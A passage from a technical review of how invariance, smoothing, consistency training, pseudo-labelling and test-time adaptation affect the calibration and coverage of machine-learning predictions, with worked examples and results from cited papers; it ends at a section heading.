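The worry that networks ignore too much predates this work on calibration. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually look for small changes to an image that change the network's answer but not the true label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for changes that alter what the image shows but not the network's answer. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing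 the network's hidden activations. The networks had not been specially trained for stability and had no built-in symmetry of the kind Berman and colleagues studied.

If the original and altered images produce the same activations, they also produce the same logits and confidence. A network that correctly labelled the original image with 99% confidence will give the altered image the same label, now wrong, with the same 99% confidence. No correction applied to the logits afterwards can separate the two images, because their logits are identical.

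Training for robustness can make a network more likely to ignore changes that should alter its answer. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance of each training image. That distance is a guess about which changes are harmless, but in some directions even a small change can alter the true label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks with label-changing alterations within such a distance and found that robustly trained networks were more vulnerable than undefended ones.

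Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to cross-entropy, the same log loss that Horowitz and Gal rely on to keep confidence accurate. The two positions are compatible because log loss rewards correct probabilities only on the inputs that occur in training. If one feature is enough to predict the label on those inputs, a network can reach a very low loss while ignoring every other feature, and the loss doesn't show how the network will behave on images in which the features disagree.

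## Why lower variance can hide error

Averaging neighbouring predictions removes real differences along with noise. Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in curve fitting, where they can calculate how smoothing affects a margin of error. The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change if the researcher collected the data again. Its bias is the gap between its average over such repetitions and the truth. Researchers can estimate the variance from their data, but the bias depends on the truth they are trying to find. Smoothing therefore narrows a margin of error calculated from the variance alone, even when it moves the estimate further from the truth.

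### Bias and coverage in kernel regression

Suppose a survey records the ages and earnings of many people, and a researcher wants to know average earnings at age 50. Few respondents are exactly 50, so kernel regression averages over people of nearby ages and gives more weight to those closest to 50. The bandwidth $h$ sets how wide a range of ages the average covers. A larger bandwidth includes more people, which reduces noise. But if earnings peak at 50, the people it adds earn less on average than 50-year-olds, so the estimate is too low.

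For a smooth curve and $n$ respondents, the two quantities are approximately

$$\text{bias} = A h^2, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{B}{\sqrt{nh}},$$

where $A$ depends on how sharply the curve bends and $B$ on the noise. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, $A^2h^4 + B^2/(nh)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $4A^2h^4 = B^2/(nh)$, so four times the squared bias equals the variance. At the bandwidth with the lowest mean squared error, the bias is therefore half a standard deviation.

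The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. Its coverage is the share of repeated surveys in which it contains the truth. If the bias is $t$ standard deviations, the coverage is

$$\Phi(1.96 - t) - \Phi(-1.96 - t),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With no bias this is 95%. With $t = 0.5$ it is 92.1%, the figure that Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, give for the best bandwidth. At a bandwidth 50% larger, they report 71.9%. Doubling the bandwidth multiplies the bias by four and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$, which raises $t$ to 2.83 and cuts coverage to about 19%.

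The table sets the standard deviation at the best bandwidth to 1. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Bandwidth relative to the best | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error | Margin on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.77 | 94.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.96 | 92.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.82 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 1.39 | 19.3% |

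Bandwidths of 0.5 and 1.5 give estimates with almost the same typical error, but their intervals differ greatly in coverage because the intervals account for noise but not bias. Noise makes up nearly all of the error at 0.5, while bias makes up most of the squared error at 1.5.

These figures assume a second-order kernel (a symmetric weighting for which bias grows with the square of the bandwidth), normal errors, a known variance and a large sample. They also assume the largest bias possible for a given limit on how sharply the curve bends. If earnings rose in a straight line with age, the differences between people younger and older than 50 would cancel out, and a wide bandwidth would add no bias.

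### Correcting for the bias

More data does not restore the missing coverage at the best bandwidth. That bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows, and both the bias and the standard deviation shrink with it, but the bias stays at half the standard deviation. Calonico, Cattaneo and Farrell (2015) point out in *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference* that most popular software nevertheless used this bandwidth for intervals by default.

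One remedy is undersmoothing, which means choosing a smaller bandwidth to make the bias negligible and accepting a wider interval. Another is to estimate the bias from the curve's bend and subtract it. Hall found in 1992 that undersmoothing gave more accurate coverage than bias correction. Calonico and colleagues attribute that result to Hall's margin of error, which left out the noise in the estimated bias. When they included this noise, bias correction was at least as accurate as undersmoothing, and more accurate when the curve was smooth enough to estimate the bias well.

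Armstrong and Kolesár keep the best bandwidth and widen the interval from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors, just enough to allow for a bias of half a standard deviation. This requires the researcher to state in advance how sharply the curve may bend. Earlier impossibility results, which they cite, show that researchers cannot determine this limit from the data without further assumptions.

A study's conclusion can depend on the limit. An earlier analysis found that helping poor American counties apply for Head Start, a federal programme, had a large and significant effect on child mortality. When Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for possible bias, the uncertainty was much larger than originally reported, unless they assumed the underlying curves were almost straight.

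### Priors that are too smooth

Bayesian intervals can fail in the same way. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible truths, and combines it with data to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible set is a central region that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

Suppose the true value is 1 and a single measurement $Y$ has normal noise with variance 1. The prior is normal, with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. The posterior then has

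$$\text{mean} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,Y, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the 95% interval is half the measurement plus or minus 1.39, and it contains the truth in 96% of repetitions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the interval is one eleventh of the measurement plus or minus 0.59, and it contains the truth about twice in 10,000 repetitions. The tighter prior narrows the interval and pulls its centre towards zero.

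For a single number, enough measurements eventually outweigh the prior. *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) shows that this need not happen for a whole curve, which has infinitely many components, from its broad shape to ever finer detail. However large the sample, the prior still outweighs the data for the finest detail. If the prior assumes a smoother curve than the true one, coverage can fall to zero as the data accumulate, because the credible set is too small and in the wrong place. If the prior assumes a rougher curve, coverage tends to 100%, but the size of the set is still of the right order of magnitude. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reports the same pattern in related problems.

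Knapik and colleagues show that credible sets for curves have zero coverage only when the prior is too smooth, not in general, as an earlier analysis had concluded. They suggest using priors slightly rougher than the true curve.

Their result is relevant to training penalties because the posterior mean is also the curve that minimises squared error plus a penalty on roughness. A consistency loss can similarly act as an assumption that outputs vary little between related inputs. If that assumption is wrong, a small spread in the outputs may reflect the penalty more than the data. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, so it gives no coverage figure for them.

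### The spread between retrained networks

Engineers often estimate a network's uncertainty by training several copies with different random seeds and looking at how much their predictions differ. For one input, suppose every copy gives the same answer, which is right with probability $a$. Let $c$ be the confidence of a randomly chosen copy and $\bar c$ the average over copies. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-a)^2\big] = (\bar c-a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

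The first term on the right is the squared shared error, and the second is the spread. Retraining reveals the spread without labels, but estimating the shared error requires labelled data.

Suppose five copies of a model label a photograph "husky" with confidences of 0.83, 0.87, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, when the true chance of being right is 0.82. Their average is 0.91 and their standard deviation is 0.057. Two standard deviations below the average is 0.80, so the true value is within that range. If training halves the differences between the copies without changing their average, the mean squared error falls from 0.0113 to 0.0089, so the copies are more accurate on average. But two standard deviations below the average is now 0.85, so 0.82 no longer looks plausible from the spread.

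An ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network. If their errors vary independently, averaging $M$ copies divides the variance by $M$ but doesn't change the error their probabilities share. When the copies favour different classes, averaging also lowers confidence, as averaging over neighbouring inputs does, and this can correct overconfidence. Training the copies to agree weakens this correction. That may be better for networks that are already underconfident, as some trained on mixed inputs are.

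### Reducing churn

Companies that retrain their models often have reason to want successive copies to agree, since a service that changes many of its answers after each update is hard to rely on. Churn is the share of inputs on which two trained copies give different answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) reports 15% churn between two copies of an ImageNet network that were each right on 76% of test images. Even with the same initial weights, data order and random image alterations, copies trained on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7% of CIFAR-10 images, because the hardware does not repeat its calculations exactly.

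Two copies give different answers only if their probabilities differ by enough to overcome the top class's lead. If one copy gives two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the answer changes when more than 0.05 moves from the first class to the second. At 0.95 and 0.05, more than 0.45 has to move. Training can therefore reduce churn by bringing the copies' probabilities closer together, or by raising confidence until the differences between copies rarely change the answer.

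Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested two penalties that make predictions more confident. The first penalizes the entropy of the predictions and uses no labels. On ImageNet it reduced churn only from 15.2% to 14.9%, while ECE rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. The second pushes predictions away from equal probabilities. On CIFAR-100 it reduced churn from 26.8% to 25.6% and raised ECE from 15.2% to 21.8%.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used co-distillation to bring probabilities closer together. Two networks train at the same time with a penalty on the difference between their outputs, and the engineer keeps one of them. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) had already tested this method as a way to reduce churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a symmetric version of the KL divergence as the penalty and measured churn between networks from separate runs. Each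 table cell gives the percentage for ordinary training first and co-distillation second. The last column is calculated from their figures for accuracy and for churn on misclassified images.

| Dataset | Churn | ECE | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that a second copy repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7, 4.3 | 4.0, 3.9 | 6.0, 5.4 | 2.8, 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8, 17.7 | 15.2, 11.4 | 26.7, 23.4 | 8.4, 12.7 |
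| ImageNet | 15.2, 11.5 | 3.7, 2.4 | 24.0, 23.3 | 13.3, 15.7 |

Co-distillation improved accuracy on all three datasets and clearly lowered ECE on two. On CIFAR-10, churn fell by a quarter, but the change in ECE was no larger than the variation between runs. Co-distillation also lowered overall confidence, which may explain part of the improvement in ECE. Temperature scaling could lower confidence with less computation.

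However, disagreement between copies became a less useful warning of error. On CIFAR-100, the networks made fewer mistakes, but the number that a second copy repeated rose by half. When two copies agreed, the share of answers that were wrong rose from 11% to 15%. Someone who checks a prediction by retraining the network would miss more errors after co-distillation, even though the network is more accurate and has a lower ECE.

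The choice of penalty also made a large difference to calibration. An older form of co-distillation, which uses cross-entropy, had almost the same churn on ImageNet as the KL version (11.6% against 11.5%) but a much higher ECE (12.0% against 2.4%). Cross-entropy's extra reward for confidence may explain the gap. The KL version also updated the two networks differently during training, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

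*Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) uses label smoothing to reduce churn. Label smoothing tends to lower a network's confidence, whereas an entropy penalty, which can also reduce churn, raises it. We therefore can't tell from low churn alone whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

### When stability makes intervals more trustworthy

Research on algorithmic stability gives a more favourable picture. Here the change is to the training data: a learning procedure is stable if removing one training example hardly changes its predictions on new inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, study how this affects intervals for a numerical outcome, such as the price of a house. An older method, the jackknife, builds a 90% interval as follows:

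1. Remove one example, train on the rest, and record the size of the error on the removed example.
2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Train on all the examples and predict the new outcome.
4. Extend the interval on each side of the prediction by a margin that about 90% of the recorded errors do not exceed.

The recorded errors come from leave-one-out models, each trained without one example, so they may not match the final model's errors if the training procedure is unstable. Barber and colleagues construct an extreme case in which adding the last example always makes the model less accurate, and the interval never contains the outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also attributes this failure to instability. The jackknife+ protects against this failure by also using the leave-one-out models' predictions for the new input. For a 90% target, it guarantees at least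 80% coverage for any procedure that ignores the order of the examples, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the training data.

Stability brings the guarantee closer to the target. Let $\hat\mu$ be the model trained on all $n$ examples and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ the model trained without example $i$. Suppose that for a new input $X$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu(X) - \hat\mu_{-i}(X)| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \nu.$$

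If the target coverage is $1-\alpha$ and the jackknife interval is widened by $\epsilon$ on each side, its coverage is at least $1 - \alpha - 2\sqrt{\nu}$. For example, nearest-neighbour prediction averages the outcomes of the $K$ closest training examples. Removing an example changes the prediction only if it is one of those $K$, so $\epsilon = 0$ and $\nu = K/n$. With ten neighbours, 100,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage is at least 88%.

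This guarantee doesn't require accurate predictions. Stability makes the recorded errors a good guide to the final model's errors, even when those errors are large. A procedure that predicts zero for every house is perfectly stable and badly wrong, but its errors on removed examples are large, so its interval is wide. The kernel regression interval failed because it used only the estimate's standard deviation, which leaves out bias. Errors on held-out examples reflect bias, so an interval built from them widens when excessive smoothing makes predictions worse.

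Errors on training examples are a poor substitute for errors on held-out examples. Barber and colleagues show that training errors give valid intervals under a second stability condition, which requires that removing an example from the training set hardly changes the prediction for that example. Nearest-neighbour prediction generally fails this condition, because each training example is its own closest neighbour. A large neural network that has fitted almost every training label is likely to fail it too.

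Like calibration, the coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs. In the earnings example, an interval of constant width could cover too few people at age 50, where smoothing causes the most bias, and too many at other ages.

The guarantee is also an average over training sets. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, note that 90% average coverage is possible even if one training set in ten produces intervals that almost always miss. They prove that enough stability rules this out for the jackknife+ and for full conformal prediction, a related method that retrains the model for each candidate outcome. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) had found such poor coverage in linear regression with about as many variables as examples, where the learning procedure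 was highly unstable. Averaging models can provide the stability needed. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) shows that an ensemble can be stable even when its members are not, provided their predictions stay within fixed limits.

Checking whether a complex procedure is stable is difficult. Liang and Barber cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no test that can certify stability does much better than chance at recognising it. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by setting aside some labelled examples, training on the rest, and using the errors on the held-out examples to set the margin. If enough examples are held out, its coverage is close to the target for most training sets, whether or not the procedure is stable. But holding out examples leaves less data for training, so the model may be less accurate and need wider intervals.

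## Consistency training with hard targets

A hard target raises confidence, while a consistency loss based on the KL divergence does not by itself, because it is zero whenever two predictions match, even if both are 50/50.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives the first one probability $p$ on one version of an image and $q$ on another. Many training methods replace $q$ with a hard target, which treats the top-ranked class as certain. To see what this changes, let $z$ be the first class's logit minus the second's. With the target held fixed, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is

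$$p - q \ \text{ for a soft target}, \qquad p - 1 \ \text{ for a hard target on the first class}.$$

If the network predicts 0.6 on both versions, the soft target gives a derivative of zero and training leaves the confidence at 0.6. The hard target gives a derivative of −0.4, so training keeps raising $p$ toward 1. This happens whether the first class is right or wrong.

Some methods sharpen the target instead, for example by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. With two classes, this turns 0.6 into 0.69. If the network learns to match each target before the method sharpens again, the next two targets are 0.84 and 0.96. Repeated sharpening therefore moves the target toward a hard one, unless the prediction is exactly 50/50.

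### FixMatch

Hard targets are common in semi-supervised learning, where a few training examples have labels and most do not. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined them with a consistency loss in a method that many later ones copied:

1. Train on the labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Make a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it slightly and sometimes flipping it.
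3. Compute the network's probabilities for this copy, and skip the image for now unless the largest is at least 0.95.
4. Turn the top-ranked class into a hard target, known as a pseudo-label.
5. Make a strongly altered copy of the same image, using heavy random distortions and blanking out a patch.
6. Train the network to give the pseudo-label full probability on the strongly altered copy.

Training repeats all six steps at every update, so the pseudo-labels change as the network learns. With 40 labelled images, four for each class of CIFAR-10, FixMatch classified 88.61% of test images correctly. With 250 labels it reached 94.93%, compared with 93.73% for the best earlier method.

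The threshold selects pseudo-labels by confidence, which is a good guide to correctness only if the network is calibrated. In a calibrated network, at least 95% of the pseudo-labels that pass a 95% threshold would be right. If only 80% are right, training reinforces the mistakes in the other 20%. Sohn and colleagues note that few images pass early in training and more do as the network grows confident. They see this as a curriculum that arises without being designed and starts with the easy images. The process is also a feedback loop, because training on pseudo-labels raises the confidence that determines which pseudo-labels are used.

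Ordinary labels are hard targets too, but they sometimes differ from the network's prediction. Suppose 70% of the images in a group show huskies, 30% show wolves, and the network cannot tell them apart. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to "husky". Under log loss, the husky images push $p$ up with an average force of $0.7(1-p)$, and the wolf images push it down with an average force of $0.3p$. The two forces balance at $p = 0.7$, which is the correct confidence. With pseudo-labels, every image in the group has the target "husky", so nothing pushes $p$ down. Log loss is still a proper scoring rule with respect to the pseudo-labels, but not with respect to the true classes.

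The threshold keeps this group out of training while the network's confidence is near 0.7, but confidence may start much higher when labels are scarce. If only two images in the group are labelled, there is about a 50% chance that both show huskies, and a large network can fit two matching labels almost perfectly. The pseudo-labels then keep its confidence close to 1.

### The hidden entropy term

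Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, showed that most of this loss has little to do with consistency. Let $\hat y$ be the pseudo-label from the weakly altered copy, and let $p^s$ be the probabilities for the strongly altered copy. They split the unlabelled images that pass the threshold into those on which the two copies have different top classes and those on which they have the same one. The total loss is then

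$$L = -\sum_{\text{labelled}} \log p_{y} \;-\; \sum_{\text{copies differ}} \log p^s_{\hat y} \;-\; \sum_{\text{copies agree}} \log \max_k p^s_k .$$

The last sum follows from the definition. If $\hat y$ is already the top class for the strongly altered copy, then $p^s_{\hat y}$ is the largest probability. The loss is then the negative log of the network's own confidence, so the network can lower it only by becoming more confident.

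Mishra and colleagues found that, after early training, the copies agreed on more than 80% of the images that passed the threshold in all three methods they examined. So on most of the unlabelled data, the consistency loss mainly strengthens an answer that both copies already share.

The negative log of the largest probability is called the min-entropy. The more familiar Shannon entropy, $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ for two classes, is also lowest when the prediction is certain, but it has a different gradient. For $p$ of at least 0.5, the sizes of the two derivatives are

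$$\left|\frac{d}{dp}\big(-\log p\big)\right| = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \left|\frac{dH}{dp}\right| = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The table gives their values. Its last two columns multiply them by $p(1-p)$ to show the effect on the logit difference $z$.

| Confidence $p$ | Min-entropy, by $p$ | Shannon, by $p$ | Min-entropy, by $z$ | Shannon, by $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
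| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Minimising Shannon entropy hardly affects a prediction near 50/50, so the labelled examples can still determine the predicted class. Minimising min-entropy affects such predictions most. Mishra and colleagues argue that this locks in early errors, which the network can rarely undo, and therefore worsens the overconfidence that entropy minimisation is already known to cause.

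Their argument holds only for uncertain predictions. Above a confidence of about 0.78, min-entropy has a smaller gradient than Shannon entropy, so it pushes already confident predictions less. The threshold also excludes images whose weakly altered copy gets an uncertain prediction. But the loss applies to the strongly altered copy, whose confidence can be 0.6 even when the weak copy's is 0.95. At 0.6, the hard target's gradient is about four times that of Shannon entropy.

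### Calibration after semi-supervised training

Mishra and colleagues compared FixMatch and two successors, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, with a baseline that learned only from the labelled images. On CIFAR-100, all three were more accurate than the baseline but worse calibrated. In a separate run of FreeMatch on STL-10, an image dataset with ten classes, ECE was lowest near the start and rose as training continued.

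For one class of STL-10, the baseline's logits ranged from about −7 to 10, and FreeMatch's from about −10 to 15. The highest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5, so confidence rose in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Their remedy is a penalty on the images where the two copies agree. It is zero as long as the top logit exceeds every other logit by no more than a margin $m$, and grows in proportion to any excess:

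$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big).$$

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images, two per class. Each cell gives the percentage without the penalty, then with it. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which gives the average confidence if nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence.

| Method | Wrong answers | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
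| FixMatch | 31.3, 27.6 | 27.8, 21.6 | 96.5, 94.0 |
| FlexMatch | 28.3, 26.5 | 22.0, 19.7 | 93.7, 93.3 |
| FreeMatch | 23.9, 21.4 | 18.3, 14.9 | 94.4, 93.5 |

A network that gave every answer full confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate. FixMatch came close to this, with an ECE of 27.8% and an error rate of 31.3%.

Across three datasets, two amounts of labelled data and three methods, the penalty lowered ECE in all 18 cases and the error rate in 16. ECE fell mostly because the networks became more accurate. FixMatch's ECE fell by 6.2 points in the table, of which 3.7 came from fewer wrong answers and 2.5 from lower confidence. With the other two methods, average confidence fell by less than a point. The margin was 10, which still allows a network with 100 classes to reach a confidence of 99.6%.

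The most striking result is less secure than it looks. With 40 labels on STL-10, the penalty cut FreeMatch's ECE from 10.5% to 3.7%. Mishra and colleagues searched for a better margin for this case and chose 4, which limits confidence with ten classes to 86% if the network stays fully within the margin. This limit happened to be about right, because the network's accuracy was 87%. When ECE was computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, it fell only from 9.4% to 8.4%.

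Overconfidence here also has causes other than hard targets. Doubling the labelled images to four per class cut FixMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 27.8% to 13.5%, a bigger change than the penalty made. SimMatch, a related method with soft pseudo-labels, still had an ECE of 9.6% and an error rate of 15.5% with 1,000 labels. A large network can fit a small labelled set with full confidence and then pass that confidence on through its soft targets.

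Standard corrections did not help either. When Mishra and colleagues added label smoothing or focal loss to FreeMatch, ECE on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels rose from 18.3% to about 24%, and the error rate also rose.

*CalibrateMix* (2025) also states that FixMatch's fixed threshold raises accuracy but worsens calibration, and finds that newer rules for choosing pseudo-labels improve calibration only as a side effect. *CaliMatch* (2025) explains why the calibration of pseudo-labels matters for learning. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the selected pseudo-labels are wrong, the gradient differs from the one that true labels would give by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Overconfidence makes $\varepsilon$ larger than the threshold suggests. Poor calibration can also bias later analyses that use pseudo-labels as data. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) derives a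 limit on this bias in a regression from how well calibrated the labels' probabilities are.

Language models can also supply their own hard targets, as when training rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's other answers.

### Adaptation at test time

A network that performed well in the laboratory may receive images degraded by fog, camera noise or heavy compression once it is in use. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network as such inputs arrive, without labels, to keep it accurate. Here, the change that should not affect predictions is a shift in the data as a whole.

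*Tent* (2020) does this by minimising the Shannon entropy of the network's own predictions. It relies on batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the network's internal signals using an average and a spread. For each batch of test images, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the average and spread from the current batch, in place of the values stored during training.
2. Compute the predictions and their average entropy.
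3. Take a gradient step that lowers the entropy, changing only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies.
4. Keep the new values and move on to the next batch.

Tent raises a network's confidence in its current answer, as FixMatch's loss does on images where the copies agree, although Tent does not compare two versions of an image. The original argument for Tent was that networks tend to be more accurate where they are more confident. The 2020 paper acknowledged that too much progress on a substitute task can harm the real one, but held that minimizing entropy needed no special limits. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) objects that the link between confidence and accuracy does not justify making every prediction confident, since some images are too damaged or ambiguous to classify with certainty.

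Calibration experiments contradict this. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. On images with Gaussian noise, the final network's calibration error was three times the initial network's, because of overconfidence. The error grew steadily during adaptation, even though the type of noise never changed.

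They also measured ECE separately for right and wrong answers, and both rose with the severity of the corruption. A higher ECE means lower confidence in right answers and higher confidence in wrong ones. More severe corruption therefore made confidence a worse guide to which answers to trust, and no single temperature can correct that.

Tent looks better when compared with the unadapted network. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, Han, Yang and Kim (2026) tested several methods at the highest severity and averaged the results over all 15 corruptions. The table gives ECE in percent and error on a scale where the unadapted network's error is 100.

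| Method | CIFAR-10-C, relative error | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, relative error | CIFAR-100-C, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100 | 10.2 | 100 | 17.7 |
| New batch averages only | 87.4 | 4.9 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| Tent | 73.9 | 5.5 | 78.9 | 8.9 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 84.9 | 10.1 | 93.3 | 23.8 |

Tent roughly halved the unadapted network's calibration error, but all of that improvement came from the first step, recomputing the averages. Minimising entropy made the network more accurate but raised its ECE slightly, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy. Nam and colleagues' results fit this account if the new averages remove much of the initial overconfidence and entropy minimisation gradually restores it. How much returns depends on the network, the corruption and the length of the run.

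Hard pseudo-labels did much worse than Tent on both datasets, as expected from the min-entropy argument. They also left the network less accurate, which accounts for part of the difference in ECE. SHOT, which Han and colleagues also class as pseudo-labelling, matched Tent's ECE of 8.9% on CIFAR-100-C. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), SHOT minimises the entropy of each prediction while maximising the entropy of the batch's average prediction, which discourages the network from putting every image in the same class.

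### Remedies for overconfident adaptation

One precaution is to adapt only on images with confident predictions. EATA, one of the methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), uses only images whose prediction entropy is below a set threshold. When Zhang and colleagues filtered images for Tent in this way, accuracy still rose briefly and then collapsed. Such a filter still lets through images that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

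Their own method, COME, gives the network a way to lower entropy without choosing a class. From the logits $z_k$ of $K$ classes it computes $S = \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, an uncertainty $u$ and a belief $b_k$ in each class:

$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{\exp(z_k) - 1}{S}.$$

These $K+1$ numbers sum to one. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.27. COME minimises the entropy of all four numbers, so in principle the network can move towards full uncertainty as well as full belief in one class.

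COME also blocks the part of each gradient that would change the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits), so the network cannot lower its entropy simply by scaling up all its logits. With 1,000 classes and a logit vector of length 8, for example, confidence cannot exceed 0.75.

On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, most of the accuracy gain came from the second change, the restriction on the logits. Average accuracy was 52.8% with Tent, 52.7% with the new entropy alone, 60.9% with the restriction alone, and about 61.2% with both. For the worst corruption, the gain from both changes together was larger, from 10.6% to 51.7%. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on COME's confidence, but it is too loose to explain these results. With ten classes, it allows a confidence of 0.9996 even when the original network was as uncertain as possible.

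One measure of ranking quality is the share of right answers a user would have to reject to catch 95% of the wrong ones. It was 67.5% for the unadapted network, 70.1% for Tent and 66.5% for Tent with COME. Tent made the network more accurate but made its confidence slightly less useful for spotting mistakes. With COME added, confidence was slightly more useful than in the unadapted network, but a user would still have to reject about two-thirds of the right answers.

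Energy-based methods train the network to give the new test images low energy, which marks them as familiar, and don't use predicted classes as targets. The energy of an input is $E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The network can lower the energy without becoming more confident, because adding the same positive amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it can also lower the energy by raising only the top logit, which increases confidence.

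CRETTA, Han and colleagues' method, adds a restraint. It pairs each test image with a stored training image and lowers the test image's energy relative to the training image's, using the same difference in the original network as a reference. The updates weaken as the difference reaches the desired direction. On CIFAR-100-C, CRETTA had an ECE of 8.0%, against 8.9% for Tent, with slightly better accuracy. Without the paired training images, its ECE was 11.6%, worse than Tent's, so the restraint matters more than the use of energy. TEA, an earlier energy-based method, had a slightly lower ECE than CRETTA (7.7%) but needed about eight times as much computation. On ImageNet-C, TEA's approximations accumulated errors and its ECE was 7.2%, against 4.9% for Tent and 2.7% for CRETTA.

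These gains are small compared with the overconfidence that larger shifts can cause. Han and colleagues also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to test networks on styles they had not been trained on. With Tent, accuracy averaged 54% and ECE 43%, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. CRETTA reduced the ECE to 36% at nearly the same accuracy.

Nam and colleagues leave the adaptation alone and replace the confidence it produces. Their method, SICL, uses prediction stability as evidence that an answer is right:

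1. Make 20 variants of an image inside the network by adding noise to the average and spread of its early features. These tend to carry style, such as contrast and texture, more than content.
2. Count the share of variants on which the network's answer stays the same.
3. Distort the content of the features instead, and count how often the answer stays the same then.
4. Multiply the first share by one minus the second, and use the result as the confidence.

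If the answer stays the same under 19 of 20 changes of style and 4 of 20 changes of content, its confidence is $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. The factor of 0.8 is the share of content changes that alter the answer. It guards against a collapsed network, which would give the same answer to any input. SICL only measures stability and does not train for it. If training had already made the network stable under changes of style, both right and wrong answers might stay the same under them, and the count would be less useful for telling them apart.

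For a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, SICL had an ECE of 6.4%. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images had an ECE of 22.7%, because its temperature stays fixed while the network keeps changing. Nam and colleagues report that SICL's ECE was on average 13 points lower than that of four other calibration methods, but one of these often had an ECE near 50%, which inflates the average difference. SICL's ECE was 2.5 to 8.3 points lower than that of the best alternative for each dataset and type of test stream. The main comparison leaves out the adapted networks' uncorrected confidence, so it doesn't show how much SICL improved on no correction.

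Similar problems have appeared in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. A common way to adapt them is to adjust the descriptions for each test image so as to minimise the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of the image. If the copies split 55 to 45 between two classes, this produces a confident answer despite real uncertainty. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) instead matches the prediction for the original image to the average, using the KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the average. This allows the average to remain uncertain.

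*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) separates adaptation's effect on confidence from its effect on accuracy by looking at images whose predicted class did not change. Accuracy on these images is the same before and after adaptation, so any rise in the model's average confidence on them is not due to better predictions.

### Whether the accuracy is worth the cost

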